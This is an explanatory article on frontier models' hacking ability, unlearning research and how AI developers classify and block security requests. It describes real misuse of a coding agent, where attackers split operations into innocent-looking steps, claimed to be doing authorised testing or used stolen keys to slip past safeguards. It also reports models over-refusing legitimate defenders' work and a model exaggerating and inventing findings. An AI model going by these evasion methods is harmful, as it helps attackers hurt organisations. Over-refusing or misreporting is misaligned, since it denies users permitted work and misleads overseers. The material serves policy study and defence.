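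The gap is interesting because the models are so close at programming. Fable 5, which is the same model as Mythos 5, scored 80% on SWE-bench Pro, and Opus 5 scored 79.2%. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 both reached 93% after five rounds of work on ProgramBench, a test of rebuilding a program from its compiled form and documentation. Opus 5 scored higher on FrontierBench, with 43.3% to Fable 5's 33.8%, but that comparison is unfair to Fable 5 because, in Anthropic's own run of the test, its filters interrupted 26% of the attempts and passed requests to Opus 4.8.

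Two models can therefore have similar coding scores but quite different success at building exploits, so a developer may be able to separate the skills to some extent. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz attributes the model's weakness at hacking partly to training that Anthropic avoided. This is plausible because the last steps of an exploit involve specialised techniques that ordinary programming seldom requires.

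But size could also explain the gap. Mowshowitz argued in April that Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend because it was a larger model, and Opus 5 costs half as much as Fable 5, which may mean it is smaller. A larger model may be better at long chains of difficult steps of any kind, and that advantage wouldn't show up on coding tests that both models nearly master. The training explanation also doesn't easily account for Mythos Preview, which beat Opus 5 on Firefox even though Anthropic says it didn't explicitly train that model for security either. Anthropic could separate the two explanations by giving a copy of Opus 5 the security training it left out and running the same tests again.

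### What the British government's testers found

AISI reached a seemingly different conclusion. It tested early versions of Opus 5 on three simulated networks and judged that the model performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic reprints the findings in full.

The Last Ones is the simulated company network that Mythos Preview had been the first to get through. Opus 5 completed the whole attack in eight of ten attempts. Doing Life is a similar network with some basic protections, including antivirus software on every machine. No model had completed it. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one further than either Mythos model, but completed fewer steps on average and was less consistent in the later stages. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system. Only Mythos Preview had completed it, in three of ten attempts. Opus 5 didn't complete it, though on average it got further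 than Mythos 5.

AISI concluded that Opus 5 can attack small company networks with weak security once it has initial access, but drew no strong conclusion about industrial systems. As in AISI's earlier tests, the networks had no active defenders. AISI also gave the model a starting point and a goal, so it didn't have to choose a target or break in from outside.

AISI's results differ from Anthropic's verdict partly because the tests involve different kinds of work. AISI builds its networks around weaknesses that are common in real organisations, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker has to notice these weaknesses, combine them and keep track of a long operation. That takes persistence and a good knowledge of how systems are run, which a strong coding agent already has. It seldom requires turning a memory error in a hardened program into full control,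 the skill that the Firefox and ExploitBench tests measure. A model could be weaker at that skill and still do almost as well on AISI's networks.

This can't be the whole explanation, because CyScenarioBench also tests long operations on networks, and Opus 5 was well behind Mythos 5 on it. Irregular's scenarios include monitoring that responds to the attacker, which AISI's networks lack, and they penalise wrong turns and broken constraints. They may therefore reveal differences in judgement that don't show up on more forgiving networks. The gap might also shrink with a different set of scenarios, since there were only nine.

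AISI's results are too coarse to rule out a gap of that size. Eight successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. On the two harder networks, neither Opus 5 nor Mythos 5 completed the attack, so they can be compared only by how far each got. AISI also tested earlier versions of Opus 5 than the one Anthropic released.

The two reports are more consistent in their details than in their conclusions. On Doing Life, Opus 5 got as far as any model had but was less reliable over the last steps, much as it was on Firefox. AISI's finding is probably more relevant to someone defending a small, poorly protected network, and in that setting the missing security training seems to have made little difference.

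### Removing knowledge from a trained model

Published research on unlearning reports better results than Anthropic's experience would suggest, but it mostly sets an easier task.

*UNBIND* (September 2026) presents a method to stop a model from reproducing memorised code that its developer no longer wants it to output. The method detects when the model's internal state relates to the unwanted code and steers its predictions away while it is running. Across two code models and two collections of code, this cut the measured overlap with the unwanted code by 97.3% to 99.1%. Ordinary programming ability barely fell, with the models solving at most two fewer problems on HumanEval+ and six fewer on MBPP+, two sets of short programming problems.

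This shows that a developer can suppress particular code without ruining a coding model. Hacking skill is harder to suppress because it consists of abilities the model also uses for other work. Steering a model while it runs is also more like filtering than removal, since someone with a copy of the model could presumably leave the steering out. *UNBIND* also warns that a model may stop reproducing the unwanted code simply because it has become worse at programming.

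To test whether a model lacks dangerous security knowledge, researchers often use WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a 2024 benchmark by Li and colleagues. Its security section uses multiple-choice questions as a proxy for that knowledge. The aim is to make a model fail these questions while it still answers others correctly.

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (April 2026) uses WMDP in this way. The method trains a model to do badly on questions about attacks while still doing well on general computing questions. The model then did much worse on the attack questions, with minimal effect on its general knowledge or on the related harmless abilities the researchers chose to check.

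*AGT^AO* (February 2026) compares several unlearning methods on Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. The paper's own method lowered the security score and left the college computer science score almost unchanged, moving it from 50.0 to 51.0. A cruder method cut the computer science score to 15.0. When the researchers asked that damaged model which kind of fuzzer is most likely to reach every line of a program, it produced a jumble of words from the question. The model treated with the paper's own method answered correctly and gave the reason.

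The examples in *AGT^AO* also show how hard it is to decide what a model should forget. One answer that the researchers label as dangerous knowledge explains that Windows does not store passwords of more than 15 characters in an old, weak format. An attacker might want to know that, but it is also standard advice for administrators protecting their users. After treatment with one of the methods, the model declined to provide exploits. A refusal like this lowers the score without showing that the knowledge is gone.

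Older methods did much worse on code. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) tested existing techniques on coding models and found that they made the models practically unusable. Some refused to write code, while others repeated common words or produced programs with broken syntax. The paper proposes a less damaging method called PROD, which lowers the probability of the unwanted code and keeps the model's other predictions in proportion. Methods have since improved, at least for removing specific passages of code.

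None of these results necessarily holds for a frontier coding agent. Multiple-choice questions measure what a model knows about security, but an agent attacking Firefox has to read code, form a guess, test it and try again. A model could fail every question in WMDP and still work out a lot from the source code it is given. A convincing test would be to apply the unlearning method to a frontier model and report its scores on benchmarks such as ExploitBench and SWE-bench Pro before and after. Developers may have run such tests privately, and Anthropic's experiments with Opus 4.7 suggest that at least one has tried something similar.

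Such a test would also have to measure how easily the skill returns. Zhuo and colleagues retrained a small model that had solved no puzzles, and it then solved nearly half of the easiest set. Nobody had tried to remove that model's skill, but the result shows that a model that scores zero can still have considerable underlying ability. If a developer releases a model for download, users can attempt this kind of retraining themselves. A company that keeps its model private has more control over retraining, but it will still want to keep improving the model's programming. That might bring the hacking skill back, since Opus 5 became far better at exploitation than Opus 4.8 without any deliberate security training.

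## Why does a request not show whether the user is a defender or an attacker?

Developers have not yet shown that they can leave hacking skill out of a strong coding model, so they have to decide which requests the model should answer. The natural test is whether the user means harm. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* applies this test by forbidding dual-use work done with malicious intent, without proper permission, or beyond what the permission covers.

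A model that has only the request can't check whether the user has permission to test a system. Permission is an agreement between the tester and the system's owner, and what the user types doesn't determine whether that agreement exists.

A user's stated purpose helps to separate honest users from criminals only if criminals are less likely to state it, but anyone can invent a purpose or claim to have permission. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three frontier models two requests for the same actions on a company's cloud storage, with different introductions. All three models refused one request and complied with the other, although the actions would have done the same damage.

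Even a model that was very good at guessing who is an attacker would refuse many honest people, because attackers are a small minority. As an invented example, suppose that one user in a thousand is an attacker and that the model guesses correctly 99% of the time for both groups. Out of 100,000 users, it would refuse 99 of the 100 attackers and 999 honest users.

Coding agents add another difficulty because they do large jobs in small steps. An agent might list the machines on a network, check which software they run, write a script to test a login page and sort the contents of a database. Administrators routinely do all of these things. An attacker can request each step separately without mentioning the plan.

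### Two attacks that used Claude Code

Anthropic disclosed two cases in 2025 in which attackers used its coding agent in this way. Its August *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who stole data and threatened to publish it unless the victims paid. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The ransom notes typically demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin.

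Claude Code did a lot of this work, though Anthropic doesn't estimate what share. It helped break into networks, made decisions about which data to take, and analysed stolen financial records to work out how much to demand. The criminal had told it the work was authorised security testing. Anthropic banned the accounts and began building a classifier for this kind of activity.

The second case involved spying. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting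 to attack.

The group had built software that divided each attack into separate technical tasks, and Anthropic says each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for real security firms. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September because of its sustained activity, then spent ten days banning accounts and working out how far the campaign had spread.

Outside experts doubted parts of the November account, especially the 80% to 90% figure. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says that people built the software that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part. People also had to review the results between stages, because the model exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, including login details that didn't work. Klein still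 thinks the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude.

Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, told Live Science that the campaign looked more like advanced automation than true autonomy, and that existing tools and scripts could have saved similar effort. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, welcomed the disclosure but pointed out that outsiders still couldn't tell which tasks the AI had sped up. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the security researcher Daniel Card, who called the announcement a marketing stunt.

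The critics are right to be wary of the percentage. Anthropic bases it on the speed, volume and pattern of activity, and a count of actions shows little about how difficult each one was. The percentage also leaves out the work of building the software.

Outsiders can't check the attribution to China either. Klein cites overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, the choice of targets, and a nine-to-six workday with weekends off, but says he can't share all the evidence. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a state group would use an American model whose owner was likely to notice. She suggested the group may have wanted people to see what it could do.

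These doubts hardly affect the argument about intent. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the attackers used only standard techniques that defenders can already detect, and Anthropic agrees that they relied overwhelmingly on open-source penetration testing tools. If so, their requests would have looked even more like a legitimate tester's. But both accounts rest on Anthropic's private records, and Beaumont also complained that the company had published no technical traces that others could look for. Klein said that Anthropic had shared these privately.

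Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, reports that every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to individuals, now works the way the November group did. The investigators found no hacking cases that used Fable or Mythos models.

### Defenders who get refused

A developer could make its models more suspicious, but they would then refuse more honest users. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured such refusals using 2,390 real prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which American student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the prompts came from authorized defenders, so in principle the models had no reason to refuse any of them.

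The models refused 12.2% of the prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2%, and Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, 6.6%. The models most often refused requests to harden a system against attack (43.8%) and to analyse malware (34.3%), and they refused no requests to analyse logs. They refused 30.5% of prompts that contained a word such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts.

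The models refused 21.8% of defenders' prompts that mentioned their role or permission, compared with 11.6% of those that didn't. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate these claims with jailbreaks. It's also possible that students mentioned their permission mainly when asking for something that sounded dangerous.

To separate these explanations, Campbell and colleagues removed the statements from refused prompts and retried them, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because if they retried only the refused prompts, the rate could not have risen, and some prompts might have got through on a second attempt without any change. The highest refusal rate, 50% for prompts with both a suspicious word and a claim of permission, seems to be based on only about ten prompts, judging by the other published rates.

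The overall refusal rates are probably overstated as well. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it contained certain phrases, including warnings that something "could be used for" harm, which a helpful answer may also contain. In a sample of 200 answers, this method counted 50% as refusals, while human reviewers counted 35%. The models tested also date from 2024.

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested newer models in July 2026 on 39 hacking challenges from public competitions and 31 questions about a simulated security incident, which the models had to answer by searching logs. Each model attempted every challenge and question three times.

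| Model | Refusals in 117 hacking attempts | Refusals in 93 investigation attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 0 |

The hacking challenges were exercises on isolated practice systems, so every refusal there stopped harmless work. Fable 5 refused before taking any action.

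The low refusal numbers for investigations are encouraging, but they don't show that newer models have stopped refusing defenders. Investigating an incident through its logs is similar to the only kind of work that the 2024 models never refused. A fair comparison would need to include malware analysis and system hardening. The strictest products in the table refuse hacking tasks much more often than investigations, even when the user is only practising.

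### Could models judge intent better?

Campbell and colleagues think developers should respond by training models to analyse intent, using longer conversations and feedback from mistaken refusals. Training can reduce some mistakes. *PurpCode* (2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter coding model on two sets of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, one of 750 and the other of 589. The model answered over 90% appropriately and refused fewer than OpenAI's o4-mini or the Qwen3 models did.

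That result is useful for programmers whose ordinary questions contain alarming words. But the prompts were harmless whoever sent them, so a model could do well by understanding the request, without having to decide whether it came from a security tester or an attacker.

*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to that decision by asking eight models to attack websites belonging to government, healthcare, power and transport organisations. The researchers inserted their own flawed pages into copies of the real sites' traffic, so the agents appeared to be working on live systems. A good agent would look at the target, recognise it as real critical infrastructure and refuse, but this happened in only 18 of 800 runs.

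Most of the models checked the target, but this seldom changed what they did. Six of the eight refused at most 5% of the time. GPT-5.2 refused 62% of the time, usually without checking the target first. In another part of the test, the models only had to plan an assessment of a real site. Most could tell that the site was real when asked, but they almost never refused.

The models also made the opposite mistake. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every task on simple practice servers that carried the names of real websites, but it refused none of the 100 attempts on realistic servers. The two sets of requests described the work differently, and Jones and colleagues conclude that refusals depended almost entirely on the request rather than the target.

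These models are older than the ones that developers now restrict most heavily. Better training could fix part of the problem, because an agent can learn to inspect a system before touching it and to act on what it finds. But even a perfect inspection would show only what the system is. A hospital's security team has good reason to test the hospital's real website, and an agent working for that team would see what an intruder's agent sees. Jones and colleagues accept that agents can't reliably verify permission. They propose that agents always refuse to attack the four kinds of critical infrastructure, always help with obvious practice targets, and otherwise decide by context. They say most security work falls into the last group.

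### What more context can prove

A developer could ask for evidence from outside the conversation. For example, if a user has the right to change a software project, the agent has good reason to think that finding and repairing flaws is part of the user's job. That right is much better evidence than a claim in a prompt, and better than possession of private source code, which may be stolen. But it doesn't make an exploit safe to hand over, because an exploit for a widely used program works against everybody who runs the affected version.

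An account's history can't show who is using the account today, though it can show years of ordinary programming or a sudden change that deserves attention. Anthropic found that attackers steal its customers' access keys partly so that their activity appears to be the customer's. One politically motivated attacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, mixing requests in with those of the keys' rightful owners. Honest new users also have no history to support their requests.

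A genuine signed scope of work shows that an owner has given a tester permission, usually for listed systems and dates. In tests by Jones and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes asked for such documents after it had helped, but the researchers note that a user could easily forge them. A developer could contact the owner to confirm a document, but this takes time and has to happen outside the model. Somebody would still have to make sure that the tester stayed within the agreed scope.

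A good professional record doesn't show that a user is a defender either. One extortionist in Anthropic's 2026 report claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, this person's record with those companies would have looked like that of a successful security researcher.

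### Judging the task and the user

The type of task is therefore a more practical basis for a decision. Linder and colleagues, whose work the British government's AISI partly funded, propose that developers ignore the stated purpose and look at what the answer would do. Under their framework, the developer assesses how much of an attack the model would be carrying out, how much harm the attack could cause, and how much expertise it would take. The developer then weighs these against how much the answer would help defenders and how often legitimate users ask for it.

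Requests about a private codebase differ in how much they would contribute to an attack. Searching the code for common flaws contributes little, because most of the work remains. Writing an exploit for each flaw contributes much more. If the model also finds systems to attack and runs the exploits against them, it has done most of the job. A developer can choose which of these tasks its model will refuse without knowing who is asking. Refusing to write exploits will also block honest testers who need them, but the developer at least knows what kind of work it is refusing.

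The ratings still involve judgement. Linder and colleagues' experts disagreed about how much skill some tasks take, and they estimated how common a request is largely from their own work experience. Developers could replace some of these estimates with data on what their users ask for.

Linder and colleagues suggest giving more help to users whose identity the developer has verified, to serve the testers whom such a rule shuts out. Verifying identity doesn't reveal intent, but the developer can do it once, outside the conversation, and use stronger evidence than a prompt can contain. The developer also then knows whom to hold responsible if something goes wrong.

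Such a check can make a large difference. After Kassianik and colleagues passed OpenAI's first level of verification, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on the same hacking challenges rose from 9.4% to 87.2%. This wasn't a controlled test, and something else may have changed between the two runs, since Sol's score on the incident questions fell from 91.4% to 78.8%. But 106 of the 117 attempts before verification ended in refusal, so fewer refusals must explain most of the improvement.

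Attackers can still get around rules based on the task by dividing their work into small pieces, each of which may be permitted. Linder and colleagues therefore say their framework is necessary but not sufficient, and that developers also need to look for patterns across many requests. Anthropic caught the November group this way, but only after the group had broken into several targets.

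## Which security tasks do developers block, and which do they allow?

A developer that decides what to block by task has to say which tasks its models will refuse. Anthropic did this in unusual detail in July 2026, when it brought Fable 5 back after a short suspension.

### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic sorts security requests into four categories and describes how it wants Fable 5's classifiers to treat each one.

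| Category | Examples from Anthropic's list | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, developing malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools already find, testing the web's encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
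| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, log analysis | Allow |

Security skills can serve both attackers and defenders, so Anthropic considers how useful a task is to each. Ransomware, which locks up a victim's files until the victim pays, is very useful to criminals but offers defenders very little. Reading a company's logs for signs of a break-in is very useful to defenders and offers criminals little. Linder and colleagues propose a similar weighing of harm against defensive value, but they rate each task on several scales, while Anthropic publishes only the resulting categories.

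This principle explains most of the prohibited list, but not the ban on techniques for hiding from antivirus software. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of these. A penetration tester, for example, may need to know whether a client's antivirus software would notice an intruder. Anthropic prohibits the techniques anyway because they can do so much harm and appear so often in real attacks. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, a help page for its other models, defines prohibited use more narrowly, as activity that is almost always malicious and has little or no legitimate defensive use. Hiding from antivirus software doesn't fit that definition well.

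The difference matters to professionals because, on the Opus and Sonnet models, Anthropic would lift blocks on high-risk dual use for vetted users but not blocks on prohibited use. Anthropic may since have softened this policy. The October rules of its verification programme bar every user from mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which make a system unavailable), physical damage, extortion and election interference, along with any request in which the user states a malicious intent. Most of these are outcomes rather than techniques, and the list includes neither malware nor hiding from antivirus software. Anthropic presents the items as examples, so it may still refuse both. But a rule about outcomes suits professional testers better, since they use an attacker's techniques without doing the damage.

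A task's category can also depend on its target. Anthropic rates a security assessment of an industrial control system, a payment system or the core of a phone network as high-risk dual use. It prohibits using software to interfere with a physical process, such as the running of a power station or a medical device.

Low-risk dual-use requests are the hardest for users to predict, because they may or may not be blocked. Anthropic isn't very worried about these requests, but it blocks many of them as part of its safety margin, which is the set of probably harmless requests a developer blocks in order to miss fewer harmful ones. The margin also includes some benign requests, which Anthropic counts as false positives.

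One routine request can also span three categories. Suppose a maintainer asks Fable 5 to find and fix all the security flaws in a project. Fixing simple or already identified flaws is benign, looking for ordinary flaws is low-risk dual use, and looking for the most difficult ones is high-risk. The maintainer can't know beforehand which kinds the project contains.

Malware research has a similar problem. Anthropic rates reverse engineering malware, or working out what it does, as benign, but prohibits modifying it. An analyst who alters a sample to make it run in a laboratory is doing both.

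The four categories leave out fraud, cheating in games and automated captcha solving, among other activities. Separate classifiers block some of these, and Anthropic doesn't consider others harmful.

### Flaws that other models can already find

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) gave finding vulnerabilities as an example of an ambiguous request, which the company's classifiers would block. In July, Anthropic split this activity into two categories.

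Fable 5 is now meant to refuse only what Anthropic calls high-uplift vulnerability finding, which is finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. Uplift is what a model adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools. An attacker gains little by using Fable 5 if other models can find the same flaw, and a maintainer benefits from finding and fixing it first.

Anthropic notes that security researchers and the US government have long believed that responsible reporting of flaws helps defenders more than attackers. Anthropic is stricter about exploits and blocks the model from generating them automatically, because attackers can sometimes build one from a public report or from the patch that fixes a flaw.

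Under this rule, the line moves whenever a rival's model improves. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in Log4j, a logging library that many Java programs use. In the example, someone uses a jailbreak to make a model find the flaw. Anthropic rates the jailbreak as more severe if this happens in December 2021 and no other tool can find the flaw. If the model does the same thing today, the rating drops to the bottom of the scale, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it.

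This is an easy example because nearly five years separate the two dates. The weeks just after a flaw becomes public are a harder case, because many systems are still unpatched and an exploit is especially valuable. Finding the flaw no longer gives an attacker any advantage, so a rule about finding flaws offers no protection, and Anthropic has to rely on its separate block on exploits.

The rule is also hard to apply because no one can tell how difficult a flaw is to find before it has been found. In June, Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several vulnerabilities. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, also found these flaws, so it concluded that the researchers had not unlocked any unique ability. A classifier can't run that comparison while a user waits, so it has to rely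 on indirect signs, such as the wording of the request or the kind of code involved.

The rule also hurts defenders, because Fable 5 should refuse to look for the flaws that only it can find, and those flaws are a maintainer's best reason to use it instead of a cheaper model. Anthropic accepts this drawback for unvetted users because an attacker who found such a flaw first could use it before anyone else knew about it.

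Anthropic's own releases also change which flaws Fable 5 has to avoid, because Anthropic counted Opus 4.8 among the other models in its June comparison. In July, it let everyone search source code with Opus 5, which is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities. Taken literally, the rule for Fable 5 should then have left it few flaws to avoid in source code.

If several developers adopted the same rule, each could relax its limits because the others had relaxed theirs. By releasing a model widely, one developer would then loosen the limits on all the others. The change would be permanent if people could download the model, because the developer couldn't withdraw it.

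### Source code and binaries

Anthropic lets anyone use Opus 5 to find vulnerabilities in source code, but its classifiers block searches for vulnerabilities in binaries, penetration testing and exploit generation. The same rules apply to Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. By default, requests blocked on either model go to Opus 4.8.

It is much easier to check whether a user has supplied source code or a binary than to judge how hard a flaw is to find. Users can also predict the result, so a programmer who wants a security review of a project before release knows that the request should go through.

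Anthropic says it blocks searches of binaries because this method is "more likely to be associated with malicious actors". That is plausible, since the makers of a closed-source product can search its source code and have less need to search the binary. But Anthropic gives no figures in the launch announcement, so the difference could be large or small.

Many defenders also have only the binary. Hospitals seldom get the source code for the medical devices they buy, and banks seldom get it for supplier software they want to check before installing. Even a company with the source code may want to examine the compiled version, because that is what its customers run. OpenAI treats analyzing binaries as normal defensive work and offers GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users partly for that purpose.

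The rule also does little to protect open-source software, because Opus 5 will help an attacker search public code for flaws as readily as it will help a maintainer. Many companies build open-source libraries into their products, so a flaw that an attacker finds this way may also affect a lot of closed-source software.

There is a better argument than Anthropic's for being stricter about binaries than about source code. Someone who finds a flaw in source code can often fix it or send the maintainers a patch, while an outsider who finds one in a binary usually has to report it and wait for the vendor to fix it. The discovery is therefore less immediately useful for defence but just as useful for attack. This makes stricter limits on binaries reasonable under Anthropic's own test, which weighs how much a task offers each side, even if most people who study binaries are honest.

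This argument doesn't apply to the hospital or the bank, which could refuse to buy a product or disconnect it from the network. It also doesn't help maintainers who want a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real. Opus 5 should find the flaw and write the patch for them, but they have to build the exploit themselves or get vetted.

### How OpenAI and Google describe their limits

OpenAI's rules are spread over product pages, announcements and system cards. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 security-specific safety training, then added further safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. According to its guidance for Codex users, OpenAI trains the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials. The guidance lists penetration testing, vulnerability research, large-scale scanning and malware analysis as dual use.

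The training has since changed to suit coding agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that since GPT-5.5 the company has added simulated agent tasks, which teach the model to avoid actions that increase the risk of an attack as well as to give safe answers. Training on conversation alone leaves a gap because an agent can run a damaging command while its written reply looks harmless. OpenAI builds the newer test versions of these tasks from records of real security-related use.

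The table compares what the two companies' published rules offer to people who haven't passed any checks.

| Task | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Secure coding and patching known flaws | Allows | Allows |
| Finding flaws in source code | Opus 5 allows it; Fable 5 should refuse the hardest flaws | Allows code review; restricts large-scale searches by agents |
| Analysing malware | Fable 5 should allow it | Refuses some requests |
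| Searching binaries for flaws | Opus 5 blocks it | Refuses some requests |
| Developing exploits | Blocks | Blocks almost all requests |
| Developing or deploying malware | Blocks | Blocks deployment, even for vetted users |

The entries in OpenAI's middle rows come partly from *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), where OpenAI says that vetted users get fewer refusals when they analyse malware or reverse engineer binaries. This implies that other users get more. For malware, the companies may differ less than they appear to, because Anthropic's October rules also list malware analysis as a reason to apply for vetting.

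The companies use different tests to limit the search for software flaws. For Fable 5, Anthropic's limits depend on how hard the flaw is to find, and for Opus 5, on whether the user has the source code. OpenAI's limits for GPT-6 Astra depend on scale. It allows only vetted users to do what it calls "scaled agentic vulnerability research" or to build chains of exploits. Without vetting, a programmer can ask about a suspicious function but can't have agents search a large collection of software.

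Scale is easier to observe than difficulty, and limiting it hinders attackers who want as many targets as possible. But defenders also benefit from large-scale searches. OpenAI provides free security scanning to open-source projects, which had reached more than 1,000 of them by April.

OpenAI is also more open about varying its limits by account. GPT-6 Astra has a more cautious setting for accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk, in which it refuses most of the dual-use requests it would normally allow.

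In tests published by OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra under standard access completed 2.4% of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw is real. It completed 7.4% of requests for red-teaming, which means simulating an attack on an organisation to test its defences. With the access OpenAI gives vetted defenders, it completed 92% and 76.9%, respectively. The model can therefore do this work, but in these tests the blocks stopped nearly all such requests from ordinary users.

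OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its safeguards must stop attackers from using the abilities that define its Critical grade. The system card gives three examples of the outcomes OpenAI most wants to prevent: a self-spreading exploit in widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the financial system that costs billions of dollars.

OpenAI starts from the outcomes it wants to prevent, so it can consider what a series of requests is building towards. This helps when a user divides a harmful task into smaller requests. For instance, OpenAI's monitoring may flag an account that repeatedly tries to chain exploits, even if the model refuses each time. But this approach gives users less guidance than Anthropic's categories do. A user who reads that OpenAI wants to prevent the disruption of critical infrastructure still doesn't know whether the model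 will help test a factory's control system.

Anthropic and OpenAI also seem to disagree about some techniques. Anthropic classes credential attacks and persistence (keeping access to a system after breaking in) as high-risk dual use, so a vetted tester may be able to get help with them. OpenAI says it still blocks credential theft, stealth and persistence for vetted users. But this ban may cover only unauthorised use, because OpenAI describes these as malicious activity and offers GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised penetration testing, which often involves the same techniques.

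Google's rules vary by product. *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* sets a general rule that Gemini should not encourage or enable dangerous activities that would cause real-world harm. Google Cloud's *Prohibited use cases and restrictions* is more specific about AlphaEvolve, an agent that improves algorithms by repeatedly changing and testing code. It bars users from writing scripts that automatically exploit vulnerabilities and from trying to reverse engineer encryption or exploit cryptographic protocols. Like its competitors, Google has offered a separate model to security professionals. CyberScoop reported that Sec-Gemini, an experimental assistant, would at first go only to selected organisations.

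### New limits on breaking encryption

Anthropic and OpenAI are now tightening their rules on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it. Anthropic took a fairly relaxed view in July, when it rated testing SSL and TLS, the protocols that protect web traffic, as low-risk dual use if the purpose was research.

The same month, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, that scrambles data in fewer rounds than the full version. Neither attack affected any system in use.

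On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that, while testing unreleased models, each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they found the weaknesses.

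The companies also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards will cover their internal models as well as the ones they sell, whereas Anthropic's four categories describe what Fable 5's customers can do.

Comparing what a task offers attackers and defenders helps explain the change. When a researcher finds a flaw in a program, the maintainers can often fix it with a small patch. A weakness in the underlying mathematics affects every program that relies on it, and all of them may need to replace the method. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own replacement work to take several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Until an organisation has switched, knowing how an attack works does little to help it but could help an attacker a lot.

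The rule about what other models can do is harder to apply here. Anthropic and OpenAI say that laboratories outside America are also doing this research, and they endorse the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If that is right, the new safeguards will mainly give organisations time to replace vulnerable systems.

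The companies haven't said which requests they will block or whether cryptographers can apply for an exemption. Cryptographers need to attack encryption methods because, as the companies point out, people come to trust a method when it survives repeated attempts to break it. A limit that covers only "widely used" cryptography would still let researchers attack new proposals such as HAWK. It's less clear whether it would let them attack reduced versions of AES, which nobody relies on to protect data but which cryptographers attack to learn how close the full cipher is to breaking.

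## How are requests blocked, and how many ordinary programmers are affected?

Anthropic and OpenAI use automated systems to apply their rules, and these systems make mistakes. Even a low error rate can affect many programmers, because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones and a coding agent may call its model hundreds of times in one job.

### The path of one request

Suppose a programmer asks Fable 5.2 to find out why a website sometimes locks people out of their accounts. The agent reads the project's files, including a test script that enters hundreds of wrong passwords to check that the lockout works.

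Safety training is unlikely to make the model decline the task. Anthropic tested Opus 5 without its classifiers on harmless prompts about sensitive subjects, and the model refused 0.09% of them. Fable 5 refused fewer. The prompts covered 16 policy areas, so the rate for security work alone may differ.

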